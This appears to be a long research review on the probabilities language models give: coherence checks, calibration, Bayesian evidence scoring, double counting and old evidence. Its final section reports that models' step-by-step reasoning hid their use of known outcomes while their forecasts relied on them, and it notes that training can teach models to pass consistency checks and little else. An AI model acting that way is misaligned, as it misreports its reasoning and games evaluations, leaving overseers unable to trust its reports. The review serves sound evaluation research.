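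Across 15 models, the average profit, which measures incoherence, ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but average profit separated the models much more clearly, with statistically reliable differences in 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 32 for the Brier score. Some models' training data may have included the outcomes, which would affect their accuracy, and the test covered only stock returns.

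Andrews and Sarkar also varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B. Adding a summary of how often past returns fell in each range made the answers more coherent. Telling the model to start from those frequencies made the answers much less coherent, as did adding a news headline about the company. Most irrelevant remarks also increased incoherence, some of them about tenfold. One irrelevant remark was that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The worst included a hunch that the probability was around 70%, from someone who admitted to not being an expert. Even if a hunch counts as weak evidence, the model's answers should still be consistent with each other. This is another reason for a scorer to keep everything except the claim and the evidence out of the prompt.

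The calculation is trivial for one hypothesis and a few pieces of evidence, but it takes much more computation when many claims must be checked together. Twenty logically unrelated yes/no claims have about a million combinations of truth values. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, notes that the general problem is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known for every case.

### Better calibration without better coherence

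*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) tested whether improving calibration also improves coherence, with mixed results. A version of Llama-3.1-70B with further training on human feedback had a lower calibration error (0.325 instead of 0.365), but its violations of the conjunction rule were 15% larger. Asking a smaller Llama model to reason step by step reduced its calibration error by 22% and its conjunction violations by 41%, but its answers to paraphrased questions still disagreed about as much as before. The paper concludes that common ways of reducing calibration error leave "structural violations", meaning breaches of the rules of probability, unchanged, although conjunction violations changed in both of these cases. Calibration and coherence can improve together, but they don't always, so both need to be measured.

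The same experiments show that a poor readout can look coherent. When Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking stated its confidence in its own answers, it nearly always gave a number close to 1. Such numbers satisfy the multiplication rule for conjunctions almost automatically, because 1 × 1 = 1. But the stated probabilities of rival answers to the same question, which should sum to 1, missed that total by about 5 on average. A third readout, the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed, was far better calibrated but appeared to break another rule 31% of the time.

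That rule concerns questions that require two facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Matta and colleagues reason that naming the director makes the question easier, so confidence should not fall. But a coherent person's confidence can fall if they are wrong about who the director is. Someone who believes that Fellini directed the film may be sure of the birthplace, and much less sure when asked where the real director was born, because they know nothing about that director. The 31% therefore probably overstates the incoherence.

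### Averaging

The simplest repair is to ask the model each question several times and average its answers. By the Dutch-book measure, the average of several sets of answers is never less coherent than those sets are on average. Each repetition takes one call, and the benefit depends on how much the answers vary. 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs, so averaging helped only a little. Storing only the average also discards the variation that would have shown how uncertain the number was.

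### Moving to the nearest coherent set

Another repair makes contradictory probabilities consistent by changing them as little as possible. If a model gives 0.7 for a claim and 0.6 for its negation, which implies 0.4 for the claim, the choice of how to measure the change hardly matters: the midpoint of 0.7 and 0.4 is 0.55, and the average in log odds is 0.555. The choice matters more for small likelihoods. Suppose a model gives 0.01 for P(E|not H) and 0.89 for P(not E|not H), which implies 0.11 for the first. The midpoint is 0.06 and the log-odds average is 0.034. If P(E|H) is 0.8, the likelihood ratio is 13 with the midpoint and 23 with the log-odds average. Averaging in log odds also leaves a probability of exactly zero unchanged, however strongly the answer about the negation contradicts it.

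The right repair depends on what caused the error. Suppose a model's probabilities for three exhaustive alternatives add up to 1.15. Dividing each by 1.15 corrects them if each was 15% too high, but not if each was 0.05 too high. The total is the same in both cases, so a consistency check can't distinguish them.

Dragonevskiy, extending a known result, proves that moving to the nearest coherent set lowers the total squared error whatever turns out to be true, as it did in Hahn and Oaksford's example of the two bets. Here "nearest" means the smallest sum of squared changes. But the error on one of the statements can still rise. Suppose the probabilities of "the drug works" and its negation move from 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.45. If the drug works, the squared error for "the drug works" rises from 0.09 to 0.20, and a scorer may use only that statement's probability.

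Paleka and colleagues tried a repair of this kind in a system called ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, it generates linked questions, gets the base model's forecasts for all of them and returns the corrected forecast for the original. It can then repeat the process on its own corrected forecasts. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on the news questions:

| Rule used for the correction | Violation of that rule, before and after | Average violation over ten checks | Brier score |
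|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation, four rounds | 0.036 to 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase, four rounds | 0.013 to 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence, applied four times | 0.015 to 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each correction fixed violations of the rule it targeted. But correcting for negation made the forecasts less accurate and more than doubled the violation of the conditional rule, from 0.062 to 0.131. Perhaps the model's answers to the negated questions were worse, and the correction mixed them in. This correction was the worst of the three, although it would have looked the most successful on the negation check alone. The other two improved the Brier score slightly, but Paleka and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy overall.

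The method can also be expensive. Using all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and each further round multiplies the number of calls by 49. Paleka and colleagues estimated that, with GPT-4o-mini, each question would cost about $0.02 for one round and about $2,500 for four.

Dragonevskiy tested a version that adjusts a small Qwen model's existing answers without calling the model again. Reconciling statements with their negations raised the share of correct answers from 52.7% to 61.2%. Reconciling two versions of the same statement lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8%, because it moved some answers to the wrong side of 0.5.

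### Formats that are coherent by construction

A multiple-choice question whose option probabilities must sum to 1 can't break the sum rule for exhaustive alternatives. It takes fewer queries than asking about each option separately, but it hides any disagreement between the two formats, such as the one in Jev's answers. The sum rule gives no reason to prefer either format.

Asking related questions together may also help. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 stock questions in one prompt, its incoherence fell almost to zero. But when *Beyond Calibration* sent Jev ten linked questions in a single request, its answers changed no more than they did when the researchers repeated a request. A language model that sees the questions together can choose numbers that fit together, as GPT-5 could in the election study, and checking whether they agree then reveals no errors.

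A scorer that elicits only P(H), P(E|H) and P(E|not H) always gets a coherent set of probabilities, because any three numbers between 0 and 1 are compatible. The posterior computed from them therefore obeys Bayes' rule even if the numbers are badly wrong. Also asking for P(not E|H) and P(not E|not H), in separate calls, would reveal some of these errors.

### Training on consistency

Training larger models on more text may not by itself make their probabilities coherent. In a simple theoretical case from Dragonevskiy, half of all authors assert a claim and half deny it, and 80% of those who assert it write formally, compared with 20% of those who deny it. A perfect text predictor then gives the claim 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in an informal one. Both numbers are correct as predictions about authors, but they contradict each other as probabilities of the claim, because the style of a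 question is no evidence about its answer. Chat models receive further training, so the result doesn't describe them exactly, but the same effect could plausibly make their probabilities inconsistent on contested claims, where each side has its own vocabulary.

One remedy is to penalise a model during training for the profit that an opponent could guarantee by betting against its probabilities. In Dragonevskiy's first experiment, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters learned true and false statements with or without this penalty. The penalty reduced the median negation violation from 0.331 to 0.003, but two of the four runs became consistent while becoming less accurate. Some models gave 0.5 to everything, and others gave extreme answers that were consistent with each other but largely unrelated to the facts.

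Adding a Brier-score term for statements with known answers mostly prevented collapse. Over ten runs, the violation was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 without the added terms, and accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2%. Two of the ten runs still failed the test for collapse, one of them narrowly. The Brier term alone did not reduce disagreements between question formats, but the consistency penalty reduced them by about two thirds. The same settings worked less reliably on a model with 7 billion parameters, where one run in four got only 51% of the facts right.

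Training on outcomes alone can also improve coherence, but unevenly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 54,000 forecasting questions with known answers, then applied Paleka's ten checks. The average violation fell by 15%, and the violation of the "and" rule fell by 75%, but the violation of the negation rule rose by 46%. The average can therefore improve even when violations of the rule a scorer depends on get worse.

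Training requires access to a model's weights and a supply of linked questions, and the Brier term also requires labelled facts. Training also makes the consistency checks less useful as a diagnostic, because a model may learn to pass them and little else. It would help to test the model on rules and wordings absent from its training, and on questions with known answers.

### Coherent answers can be empty or wrong

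A model's probabilities can be perfectly consistent and still give every argument a score of zero. Suppose a model gives 1/3 to each of three alternatives, 2/3 to any two of them together, and every piece of evidence the same probability under all three. By Bayes' rule, no evidence should then change the probabilities of the alternatives. A cruder model that answers 0.5 to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, as Paleka and colleagues point out, but fails the checks for conditional probabilities.

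Extreme confidence can be just as uninformative. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. This forecast is coherent but absurd. Real models may behave similarly. Dragonevskiy found that an untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had almost no measured incoherence within a single question format, but was nearly certain about most statements, including ones about invented people and places. Checking how a model's probabilities are distributed would reveal this problem, and would also reveal a model that always answers 1/3.

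A consistency check would not expose a model that treats supporting evidence as opposing evidence. Suppose a model gives the drug trial's result a probability of 0.2 if the drug works and 0.8 if it doesn't. The corresponding probabilities for "no improvement" are 0.8 and 0.2, and the model lowers its probability that the drug works from 0.30 to 0.10 after the trial. These numbers are varied, moderate and consistent, but the trial's score is −1.39 instead of 1.39. Only evidence about how drug trials turn out can show that the sign is wrong.

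## Does a score computed from elicited parts beat a direct verdict?

Coherent probabilities can still be wrong, so a more practical test is to compare their accuracy with that of a direct verdict. A researcher can give a model some evidence, ask for a final probability, and check whether a formula applied to the model's separate judgments produces a more accurate one. So far, the computed probability has been clearly more accurate in one study and clearly less accurate in another, and in two more the result depended on the dataset or the formula. All four studies tested the final answer, but none measured whether the formula gave each argument its proper share of the change in probability, which is what an argument score is meant to show.

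### Factors, networks and argument trees

BIRD (Feng and colleagues, 2025) has a language model list factors that bear on a question and give rough probability judgments about them, which a Bayesian model then combines. For the drug, the factors might include whether the trial was randomised and who paid for it. BIRD improved accuracy on classification tasks, but this doesn't show that the elicited numbers were accurate, because nobody knew the correct probabilities for those tasks (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025, *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*).

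Nafar and colleagues used eighty published Bayesian networks whose probabilities are known. They gave models each network's diagram and asked for its conditional probabilities, such as the chance of lung cancer in a smoker. Most models came closer to the published numbers than a rule that gives every outcome the same probability. For seven of eight models, asking about each outcome separately and rescaling the answers to sum to 1 worked better than asking for all of them at once. Token probabilities for the outcome names did worse than random numbers. The networks are public, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

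They also compared networks filled in by GPT-4o with GPT-4o's direct answers on nine classification datasets. They used the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Direct answers with step-by-step reasoning averaged 0.54, and random guesses 0.50. Networks whose diagrams a program had learned from the data averaged 0.57. Simpler networks, which treat all the clues as independent once the answer is known, averaged 0.61. Results varied widely between datasets. On CAD1, a heart disease dataset, the simpler network scored 0.77 and the direct answers 0.55, but on data about the *Titanic*'s passengers the direct answers scored higher, 0.71 to 0.57.

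Adding a few real cases helped more than choosing between these methods. Nafar and colleagues treat the model's estimate as a set number of imaginary cases and add the real ones to them. Suppose a model gives 0.2 for P(E|not H), the estimate counts as ten cases, and three of five real trials of useless drugs reported improvement. The combined estimate is then (2 + 3)/(10 + 5) = 0.33. With ten training cases per dataset, this method raised the simpler networks' average to 0.72, compared with 0.69 for the ten cases alone.

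Argumentative LLMs, or ArgLLMs, use similar inputs without Bayes' rule. Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026) built an interactive version, *ArgLLM-App*. A model writes arguments for and against a claim, such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030", and sometimes further arguments for and against those. When asked directly, the model also gives the claim and each argument a base score between 0 and 1. A formula then raises each score for supporting arguments and lowers it for opposing ones. Dejl and colleagues say that ArgLLMs are competitive with step-by-step reasoning at checking claims. A user can change a base score and see the verdict change.

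*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* gives a worked example of one such formula. The claim that a carbon tax reduces emissions starts with a score of 0.7. It has a supporter with a score of 0.8 (the revenue can pay for renewable energy) and an attacker with a score of 0.6 (the tax raises costs). The difference between them is d = 0.2, and the formula moves the claim a fraction d²/(1 + d²) of the way towards 1, which gives 0.712. The attacker's 0.6 measures how plausible it is that the tax raises costs, not how much more probable higher costs would be if the tax failed to reduce emissions. A carbon tax arguably works by raising costs, so a likelihood ratio might count the same argument in the claim's favour.

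### LEAP against a single reading of the evidence

Chen and colleagues' LEAP, the forecasting system that judges one item of evidence per call, has the most direct comparison. For a question with one right answer, its update is

log posterior(k) = a log prior(k) + η Σ wᵢ log Lᵢ(k) + constant

Here Lᵢ(k) is the likelihood of item i if option k is right, and wᵢ is a weight between 0.05 and 1.5 that depends on the kind of evidence. The number a sets the overall influence of the prior, and η sets that of the evidence. If all the weights are 1, this is Bayes' rule. On questions where several options can be right, strong support for an option means likelihoods of 0.85 and 0.15, a ratio of 5.7.

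Suppose "the drug works" is one such option with a prior of 0.3, and two unrelated items strongly support it. At full weight, the first raises the probability to 0.71 and the second raises it to 0.93. Removing either item lowers the probability by 0.22, which is the credit LEAP gives that item. If the item were the only evidence, its credit would be 0.41. Its log likelihood ratio is 1.73 in both cases, so the ratio is a better score for the argument itself.

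The competing method was a single prompt that gave the same model the same evidence and asked for a forecast. On 347 tasks, LEAP was more accurate with all five models, by 1.7 to 8.2 percentage points. Its Brier score was clearly better for two models, Grok-4.20-Fast (0.192 against 0.297) and GPT-5.4-mini (0.210 against 0.274), slightly better for Claude Haiku 4.5, and level or slightly worse for the other two. More than half of the tasks (190) were look-up questions that Chen and colleagues had turned into multiple-choice or numerical form, so the averages partly measure reading rather than forecasting. On a smaller sample, though, LEAP's advantage grew as the time to the outcome increased from 7 to 60 days.

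Chen and colleagues also tested where the gain came from, using GPT-5.4-mini on 60 tasks:

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Direct verdict, given LEAP's prior | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| The same, average of two answers | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| Linear opinion pool (averages probabilities) | 0.239 | 0.112 |
| LEAP without a prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
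| LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |

Giving the direct verdict the same prior closed about 28% of the gap in Brier score. Averaging two answers, which used about as many tokens as LEAP, added almost nothing. Without a prior, LEAP did worse than the direct verdict. Halving or doubling η changed LEAP's Brier score by about 0.01, so the exact strength assigned to "strongly supports" mattered little for the forecasts. It would matter much more for an argument score, which doubles when η doubles.

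The sample is small, and none of these controls recalibrates the direct verdict. LEAP shrinks an item's likelihoods when repeated answers disagree and limits how much some kinds of evidence can count. These steps make its forecasts more cautious, and Platt scaling might have some of the same effect on a direct verdict with much less computation.

### An explicit Bayes update that lost

Murphy found the opposite with the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster. This agent searches for evidence in up to ten steps, and at each step the model rewrites a short record with a probability, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. Despite the agent's name, the model writes down the new probability without calculating it by Bayes' rule. Murphy replayed the same searches for 80 questions, using Bayes' rule to update the probability instead.

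The explicit version doesn't ask for likelihoods. In separate calls, Gemini 3 Flash rates from 0 to 10 how typical the search results would be if the answer were yes and if it were no. Any particular page of text is extremely improbable under both answers, so typicality is an easier thing to judge. The log likelihood ratio for each step is then

log[(rating if yes + 0.5) / (rating if no + 0.5)]

Ratings of 8 and 2 give a ratio of 8.5/2.5 = 3.4. Adding 0.5 to each rating prevents infinite ratios and limits the ratio to at most 21. But typicality isn't probability, so the ratings for evidence with likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2 may not be in the ratio of 4 to 1. Murphy also tried asking for the log ratio in one call, but the values were inflated and often had the wrong sign.

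Murphy then tempered the update by multiplying the sum of the log ratios by a number below 1, as η does in LEAP. When that number is 0.35, a likelihood ratio of 4 has the effect of a ratio of 1.6. Tempering guards against evidence that overlaps or that the model overrates.

The direct update forecast best, with a Brier score of 0.088, compared with 0.117 for the best explicit version and 0.136 for the prior alone. (These figures are converted from the transformed score that Murphy reports.) The best explicit version used short summaries of the search results, took earlier evidence into account and had a tempering value of 0.35. When the rater saw the full text of all earlier searches, the best tempering value was zero, which means that ignoring the ratings gave the best forecasts. The direct update did better than the explicit versions even though Murphy chose each tempering value on the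 same 80 questions used for the comparison, which favours the explicit versions.

### Why the two studies may differ

In the direct method compared with LEAP, the model read everything once, whereas in Murphy's it revised a written record as it searched. In a separate test, keeping such a record improved forecasts with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but not with GPT-5.4. Chen and colleagues may therefore have outperformed a weaker direct method than the one Murphy used.

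A direct update can also reconsider old evidence. In one run, a model estimated the probability that the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" by a certain date. Its estimate stayed at 0.65 for seven steps, then fell to 0.28 in the final answer without a new search result. The model had now given weight to earlier signs that the site uses fixed map images, which take years to update. The correct answer was no. A formula that fixes each likelihood ratio when the evidence arrives can't make that correction.

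The priors may also explain some of the difference. LEAP requires a prior that does not reflect the evidence. Murphy's formula started from the market price when there was one, and a price on the day of the forecast already reflects much of the news that a search will find. Multiplying the price by a likelihood ratio for that news counts it twice. A model given both the price and the news can allow for the overlap, and a low tempering value does so crudely.

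A formula does have the advantage of giving the prior its full weight. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much of a model's initial opinion survives when a tool or a user proposes an answer. They fitted

final log odds = weight × initial log odds + effect of the evidence

The prior's weight should be 1, but on arithmetic problems it was between 0.20 and 0.65. With those weights, the drug trial's prior of 0.3 and likelihood ratio of 4 would give a posterior between 0.70 and 0.77 instead of 0.63. In logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed answers that they had correctly rejected when checking them separately. A model can apparently judge an item well and then not use that judgment in its verdict. This is a good reason to collect the judgments one at a time. However, these tasks had definite answers, and the weights could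 differ for contested claims.

### Splitting the question or computing the answer

LEAP splits the problem into parts and combines them by formula, while a direct verdict does neither. Cheng, Richardson and Chin (2026) tested these two steps separately in *Analytica*, a system that breaks a claim into a tree of smaller claims. For each of the smallest claims, a model with search tools writes a report and estimates the claim's probability. The system then combines the results up the tree by one of three methods. In the first, a model reads the reports and probabilities and states a verdict. In the second, a model chooses weights for a weighted sum, such as 0.1 + 0.5A + 0.3B. In the third, a model writes a logical formula in which "A and B" is computed as A × B, which treats A and B as independent.

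The test used 736 events from financial and prediction markets. Each cell gives the accuracy and the Brier score:

| Research tool | Whole question at once | Verdict on the parts | Weighted sum | Logical formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic search | 53.9%, 0.267 | 63.2%, 0.263 | 65.6%, 0.242 | 57.6%, 0.264 |
| Deep Research | 63.0%, 0.262 | 69.2%, 0.228 | 71.1%, 0.228 | 66.3%, 0.242 |
| Data notebook | 62.0%, 0.269 | 68.9%, 0.217 | 70.1%, 0.229 | 62.8%, 0.257 |

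Most of the gain in accuracy came from splitting the question. With basic search, a verdict on the parts was 9.2 points more accurate than answering the whole question at once, and the weighted sum added another 2.4 points. The weighted sum was always the most accurate, but its Brier score was better than the verdict's with one tool, the same with another and worse with the third. The logical formula was always less accurate than a verdict on the same parts.

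The weighted sum also varied less than the verdict when Cheng and colleagues repeated the runs, as one would expect from an average. They didn't test Bayes' rule, which is more sensitive to a single error because it multiplies likelihoods, and an error in one factor changes the whole product in proportion.

### Three copies of one report

Multiplying likelihood ratios assumes that the items are conditionally independent. This means that once we know whether the drug works, learning one item tells us nothing more about the next. Without that assumption, the ratio for the second item has to take the first into account:

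P(E₂|E₁ and H) / P(E₂|E₁ and not H)

If the second item is a copy of the first, both probabilities are 1, so their ratio is also 1. A formula that treats three copies of the drug-trial report as independent multiplies the odds by 4³ = 64 and raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.96, instead of to the correct posterior of 0.63.

LEAP allows only one item per source family, which guards against counting the same source twice. Its code ignores word order in the family names, but a source with two quite different names still counts twice. Tempering is cruder, since a value of 1/3 correctly gives three copies of the same evidence exactly the strength of one, but does the same to three independent trials.

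Real reports are often only partly independent. For example, two newspapers may interview the same doctor and each misquote some of the answers. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built an artificial version of this problem in which they could calculate the exact posterior. A hidden fact is either true or false. Two sources each produce three reports about it, and each report is right 65% of the time. The dependence between reports from the same source ranges from 0, where their errors are independent, to 1, where they always agree.

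The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth. The other columns give the average squared error, compared with the exact posterior, of three simple rules:

| Dependence | Worth of three agreeing reports | Count every report | Count only the first from each source | Count each source's majority once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
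| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping only the first report from each source discards information unless the dependence is complete. At a dependence of 0.3, it does worse than treating all the reports as independent. Taking the majority of each source's reports and counting it as one report does better than keeping the first at every dependence below 1. A scorer like LEAP could do this just as easily, but it would still need to identify which reports share a source.

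### "Count each source once"

Shao and colleagues then gave four models 2,976 versions of the problems. The prompts stated the prior, the reliability of the reports and the degree of dependence. In one condition, the prompts also included an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source and count it once.

Without the advice, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave answers that were nearly all within 0.001 of the exact posterior. With it, they followed the rule perfectly and reproduced its errors. Their average squared error rose from almost zero to 0.044 when the reports were independent. The advice made no difference when the reports always agreed.

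Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give agreeing reports too much weight. The instruction raised its error from 0.014 to 0.043 when the reports were independent, but lowered it from 0.031 to 0.001 when they always agreed. The switch from raising error to lowering it came between dependence levels of 0.3 and 0.6. GPT-6 Luna tended to give the reports too little weight and often just repeated the prior. Luna rarely followed the rule exactly, but when the reports were independent, the instruction moved its answers far enough from the prior to reduce its error from 0.079 to 0.065. The instruction had no clear effect on Luna at the other dependence levels.

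The same sentence in a prompt can therefore improve one model's verdicts and worsen another's, and you can't tell which has happened by checking whether the model follows it. A milder note to avoid both overcounting and undercounting did almost no harm to any model, but it also helped less where the strict rule helped. Opus and Sol ran with reasoning and the other two without it, which may explain much of the difference between the models.

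The models' near-perfect results also relied on exact information about the dependence. In a follow-up on 998 of the problems, Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words. Opus and Sol had both matched the exact posterior in all 998 before, but now Opus matched it in 319 and Sol in 435. Someone scoring a newspaper article will usually have even less information about the dependence.

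### How multiplied judgments reach extreme odds

People who multiply their own judgments also get extreme results. In process tracing, political scientists explain a single event by judging how well each piece of evidence fits rival explanations. Fairfield and Charman, whose method López and colleagues discuss, express each likelihood ratio in decibels, or ten times its base-10 logarithm. Ordinary evidence might be worth 3 to 7 decibels, a ratio between 2 and 5, and a "smoking gun" 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000. The researcher adds up the decibels, so small differences between two people's judgments accumulate. In López and colleagues' example of the collapsed democracy, these differences made the researcher's combined ratio about 10,000 times as large as the colleague's. Tempering the larger ratio with a value of 0.23 would reduce it to the smaller one.

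Bayesian analyses of the origin of Covid have produced similar disagreements. Weissman (2026), in *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, notes that the odds in earlier analyses vary widely, mostly because of a few extremely large likelihood ratios. Extreme odds are so easy to produce that one participant in a $100,000 debate on the question gave some as a joke. *Practically-A-Book Review*, a blog post about the debate, presented them as half serious, which its author corrected in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*.

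Weissman's own analysis favours a research-related origin, a conclusion that many scientists dispute. It starts with prior odds of 1 to 7 against that origin, which depend partly on a rough guess of 0.1 for the chance that the research would produce an especially transmissible virus. The first piece of evidence is that the outbreak began in Wuhan. Weissman gives this a probability of 0.8 for a leak from the particular line of research he considers and 0.01 for a natural origin, a ratio of 80. Someone who chose 0.05 for a natural origin would get a ratio of 16, and the final odds would be five times lower.

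*What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, argues that the main difficulty is in the likelihoods rather than the priors. One reason is that "lab leak" and "wet-market leak" are composite hypotheses that each cover many different stories. The drug example has the same problem if "the drug doesn't work" includes drugs that do harm. Suppose a trial reports improvement for 20% of useless drugs and 4% of harmful ones. If the two kinds are equally common, P(E|not H) is 0.12 and the likelihood ratio is 6.7. If nearly all the drugs that don't work are useless rather than harmful, the ratio is close to 4. So the log likelihood ratio needs no prior for H, but it does need priors for the different ways H could be false. Unless the question spells out these alternatives, a model's estimate of P(E|not H) depends on unstated priors for them.

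Weissman uses several methods to keep the odds from becoming too extreme. He gives less weight to evidence whose likelihood is hard to estimate. He doesn't count the lack of repeated animal-to-human infections separately, because it overlaps with the failure to find an infected host animal. He also averages the final probability over a wide range of priors, typically a factor of ten either way, which reduces the odds after the Wuhan evidence from about 11:1 to about 5:1. Averaging the odds instead of the probability would be a mistake, because a few very large values would dominate and make the result more extreme.

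An automatic scorer could reduce the weight of doubtful evidence by allowing for some chance that its likelihoods are wrong. Suppose the "smoking gun" memo about the collapsed democracy has a probability of 0.5 under one explanation and 0.01 under the other, a ratio of 50. If there is a 10% chance that these figures are mistaken and that the memo had a probability of 0.25 either way, the ratio becomes (0.45 + 0.025)/(0.009 + 0.025), or about 14. The same allowance, with 0.5 as the fallback probability, reduces the drug trial's ratio only from 4 to 3.3. This method shrinks extreme ratios much more than moderate ones. Even if the memo's stated probability under the second explanation were zero, the ratio would be 19 instead of infinity. But the size of the allowance is another judgment, and lowering it from 10% to 1% would raise that 19 to 199.

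## What can evidence or an argument add for a model that already knows it?

The drug trial multiplies the odds by four for someone who hears of it for the first time. But if a model is trained on most published text, its training data often already includes the trial report and much of what people wrote about it. Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980 as an objection to Bayesian accounts of science.

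### Glymour's problem

The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly from one orbit to the next, by more than Newton's theory could explain. Astronomers had known this for half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for the extra shift. Scientists took this as strong support for the theory, yet by Bayes' rule it seems to have been worth nothing. If E is already certain, P(E) = 1, and

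P(E) = P(E|H) × P(H) + P(E|not H) × P(not H)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two likelihoods, so it can equal 1 only if both likelihoods equal 1. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the posterior equals the prior.

Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, distinguished a historical question about old evidence from an ahistorical one. The historical question is how a fact that Einstein already knew could raise his confidence in 1915. The ahistorical question is why Mercury's orbit still counts as good evidence for relativity, even though it no longer changes any physicist's mind. Scoring arguments mostly requires answering the ahistorical question, because users want to know how strong an argument is regardless of what the model has read.

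### Counting the trial twice

A model that remembers the drug trial may give 1 for both likelihoods, because it knows that the trial did report improvement. The trial then scores zero. An error in the prior is harder to notice. If the model read the report and updated correctly, it will put the drug's chance of working at 0.63 instead of 0.30. A scorer that takes 0.63 as the prior and applies the likelihood ratio of 4 has counted the trial twice:

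| | Prior without the trial | Prior that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Posterior | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Difference | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Log ratio | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Log likelihood ratio | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The posterior is too high, while the difference and the log ratio are too low. Only the log likelihood ratio is unaffected.

The same model would fail the Bayes-rule consistency test. It would give 0.63 both before and after the prompt mentions the trial, although its likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2 imply a large update. Leaving the probability unchanged would be correct, since the prompt gives the model no new information.

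Dividing the prior odds by the likelihood ratio would undo the double count, taking 12/7 back to 3/7, but only if the model gave the trial its full weight. If reading the report had only doubled the model's odds, from 3/7 to 6/7, its prior probability would be 0.46, and dividing the odds by 4 would give a probability of 0.18 instead of 0.30.

It is also hard to know what was in a model's training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the cutoff dates developers publish are unreliable, and that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past them. A more direct check is a recall test, such as the one *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes for financial forecasts. The prompt gives only a company and a date and asks which way the outcome went. A model that has memorised the news coverage will give an answer, while one with no training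 data from that date should abstain. For the drug, one could ask whether a small trial reported improvement, without giving any details. A confident correct answer would be a reason to distrust the prior. An unsure answer wouldn't show that the prior is unaffected by the trial, because the model might have learned the drug's good reputation without memorising the trial behind it.

### "Suppose you didn't know about the trial"

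One reply to Glymour is to score E by how much it would change someone's belief if they didn't already know it. Colin Howson developed this view in the 1980s (Sprenger, 2015, *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*). This approach translates directly into a prompt: "Ignore the trial. How likely is it that the drug works?"

The prompt doesn't specify what else the model should ignore along with E. Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, asks what else has to be removed when E is. Scientists run some experiments only because they observed E, so the results of those experiments would have to be removed too. If the small trial led to a large one and then to the drug's approval, a model that ignores only the small trial should still be nearly certain that the drug works. Using only what people knew before anyone observed E doesn't help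 with Mercury, because astronomers in 1859 lacked most of what Einstein knew in 1915. The philosopher Ellery Eells, quoted in Eva and Hartmann (2019), *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, adds the case of someone who would have no beliefs at all without E, because knowing it once saved their life.

David Christensen proposed measuring support as P(H|E) − P(H|not E), which avoids the unconditional prior. For the drug, this is 0.63 − 0.10 = 0.53, and it stays 0.53 even if the model becomes 99% sure that the trial reported improvement. But as Sprenger notes, P(H|not E) has no clear definition once E is completely certain, because computing it means dividing by zero. To get a value, someone would again have to imagine not knowing E.

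### Can models ignore what they know?

Models are bad at ignoring what they know, even when clearly instructed to. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments, of which 201 resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs and 276 after the latest. The models did much better on the older questions, presumably because they knew many of the answers. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed only 48% of this advantage, leaving the 52% that *AI forecasting in 2026* cites. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics.

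The older questions weren't simply easier, since early human forecasts had similar Brier scores on both sets (0.232 on the older and 0.243 on the newer, where lower is better). DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 on questions from late 2024, a period its training data covered. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended earlier, scored 0.204 on the same questions.

Reading a model's reasoning won't reveal whether its forecast draws on knowledge of the outcome. When told to use only information from before the cutoff and to reason step by step, the models avoided explicitly mentioning later events about 98% of the time, but their forecasts still reflected the outcomes. Models trained specifically to reason had a larger remaining gap in Brier score than the others (0.097 against 0.067).

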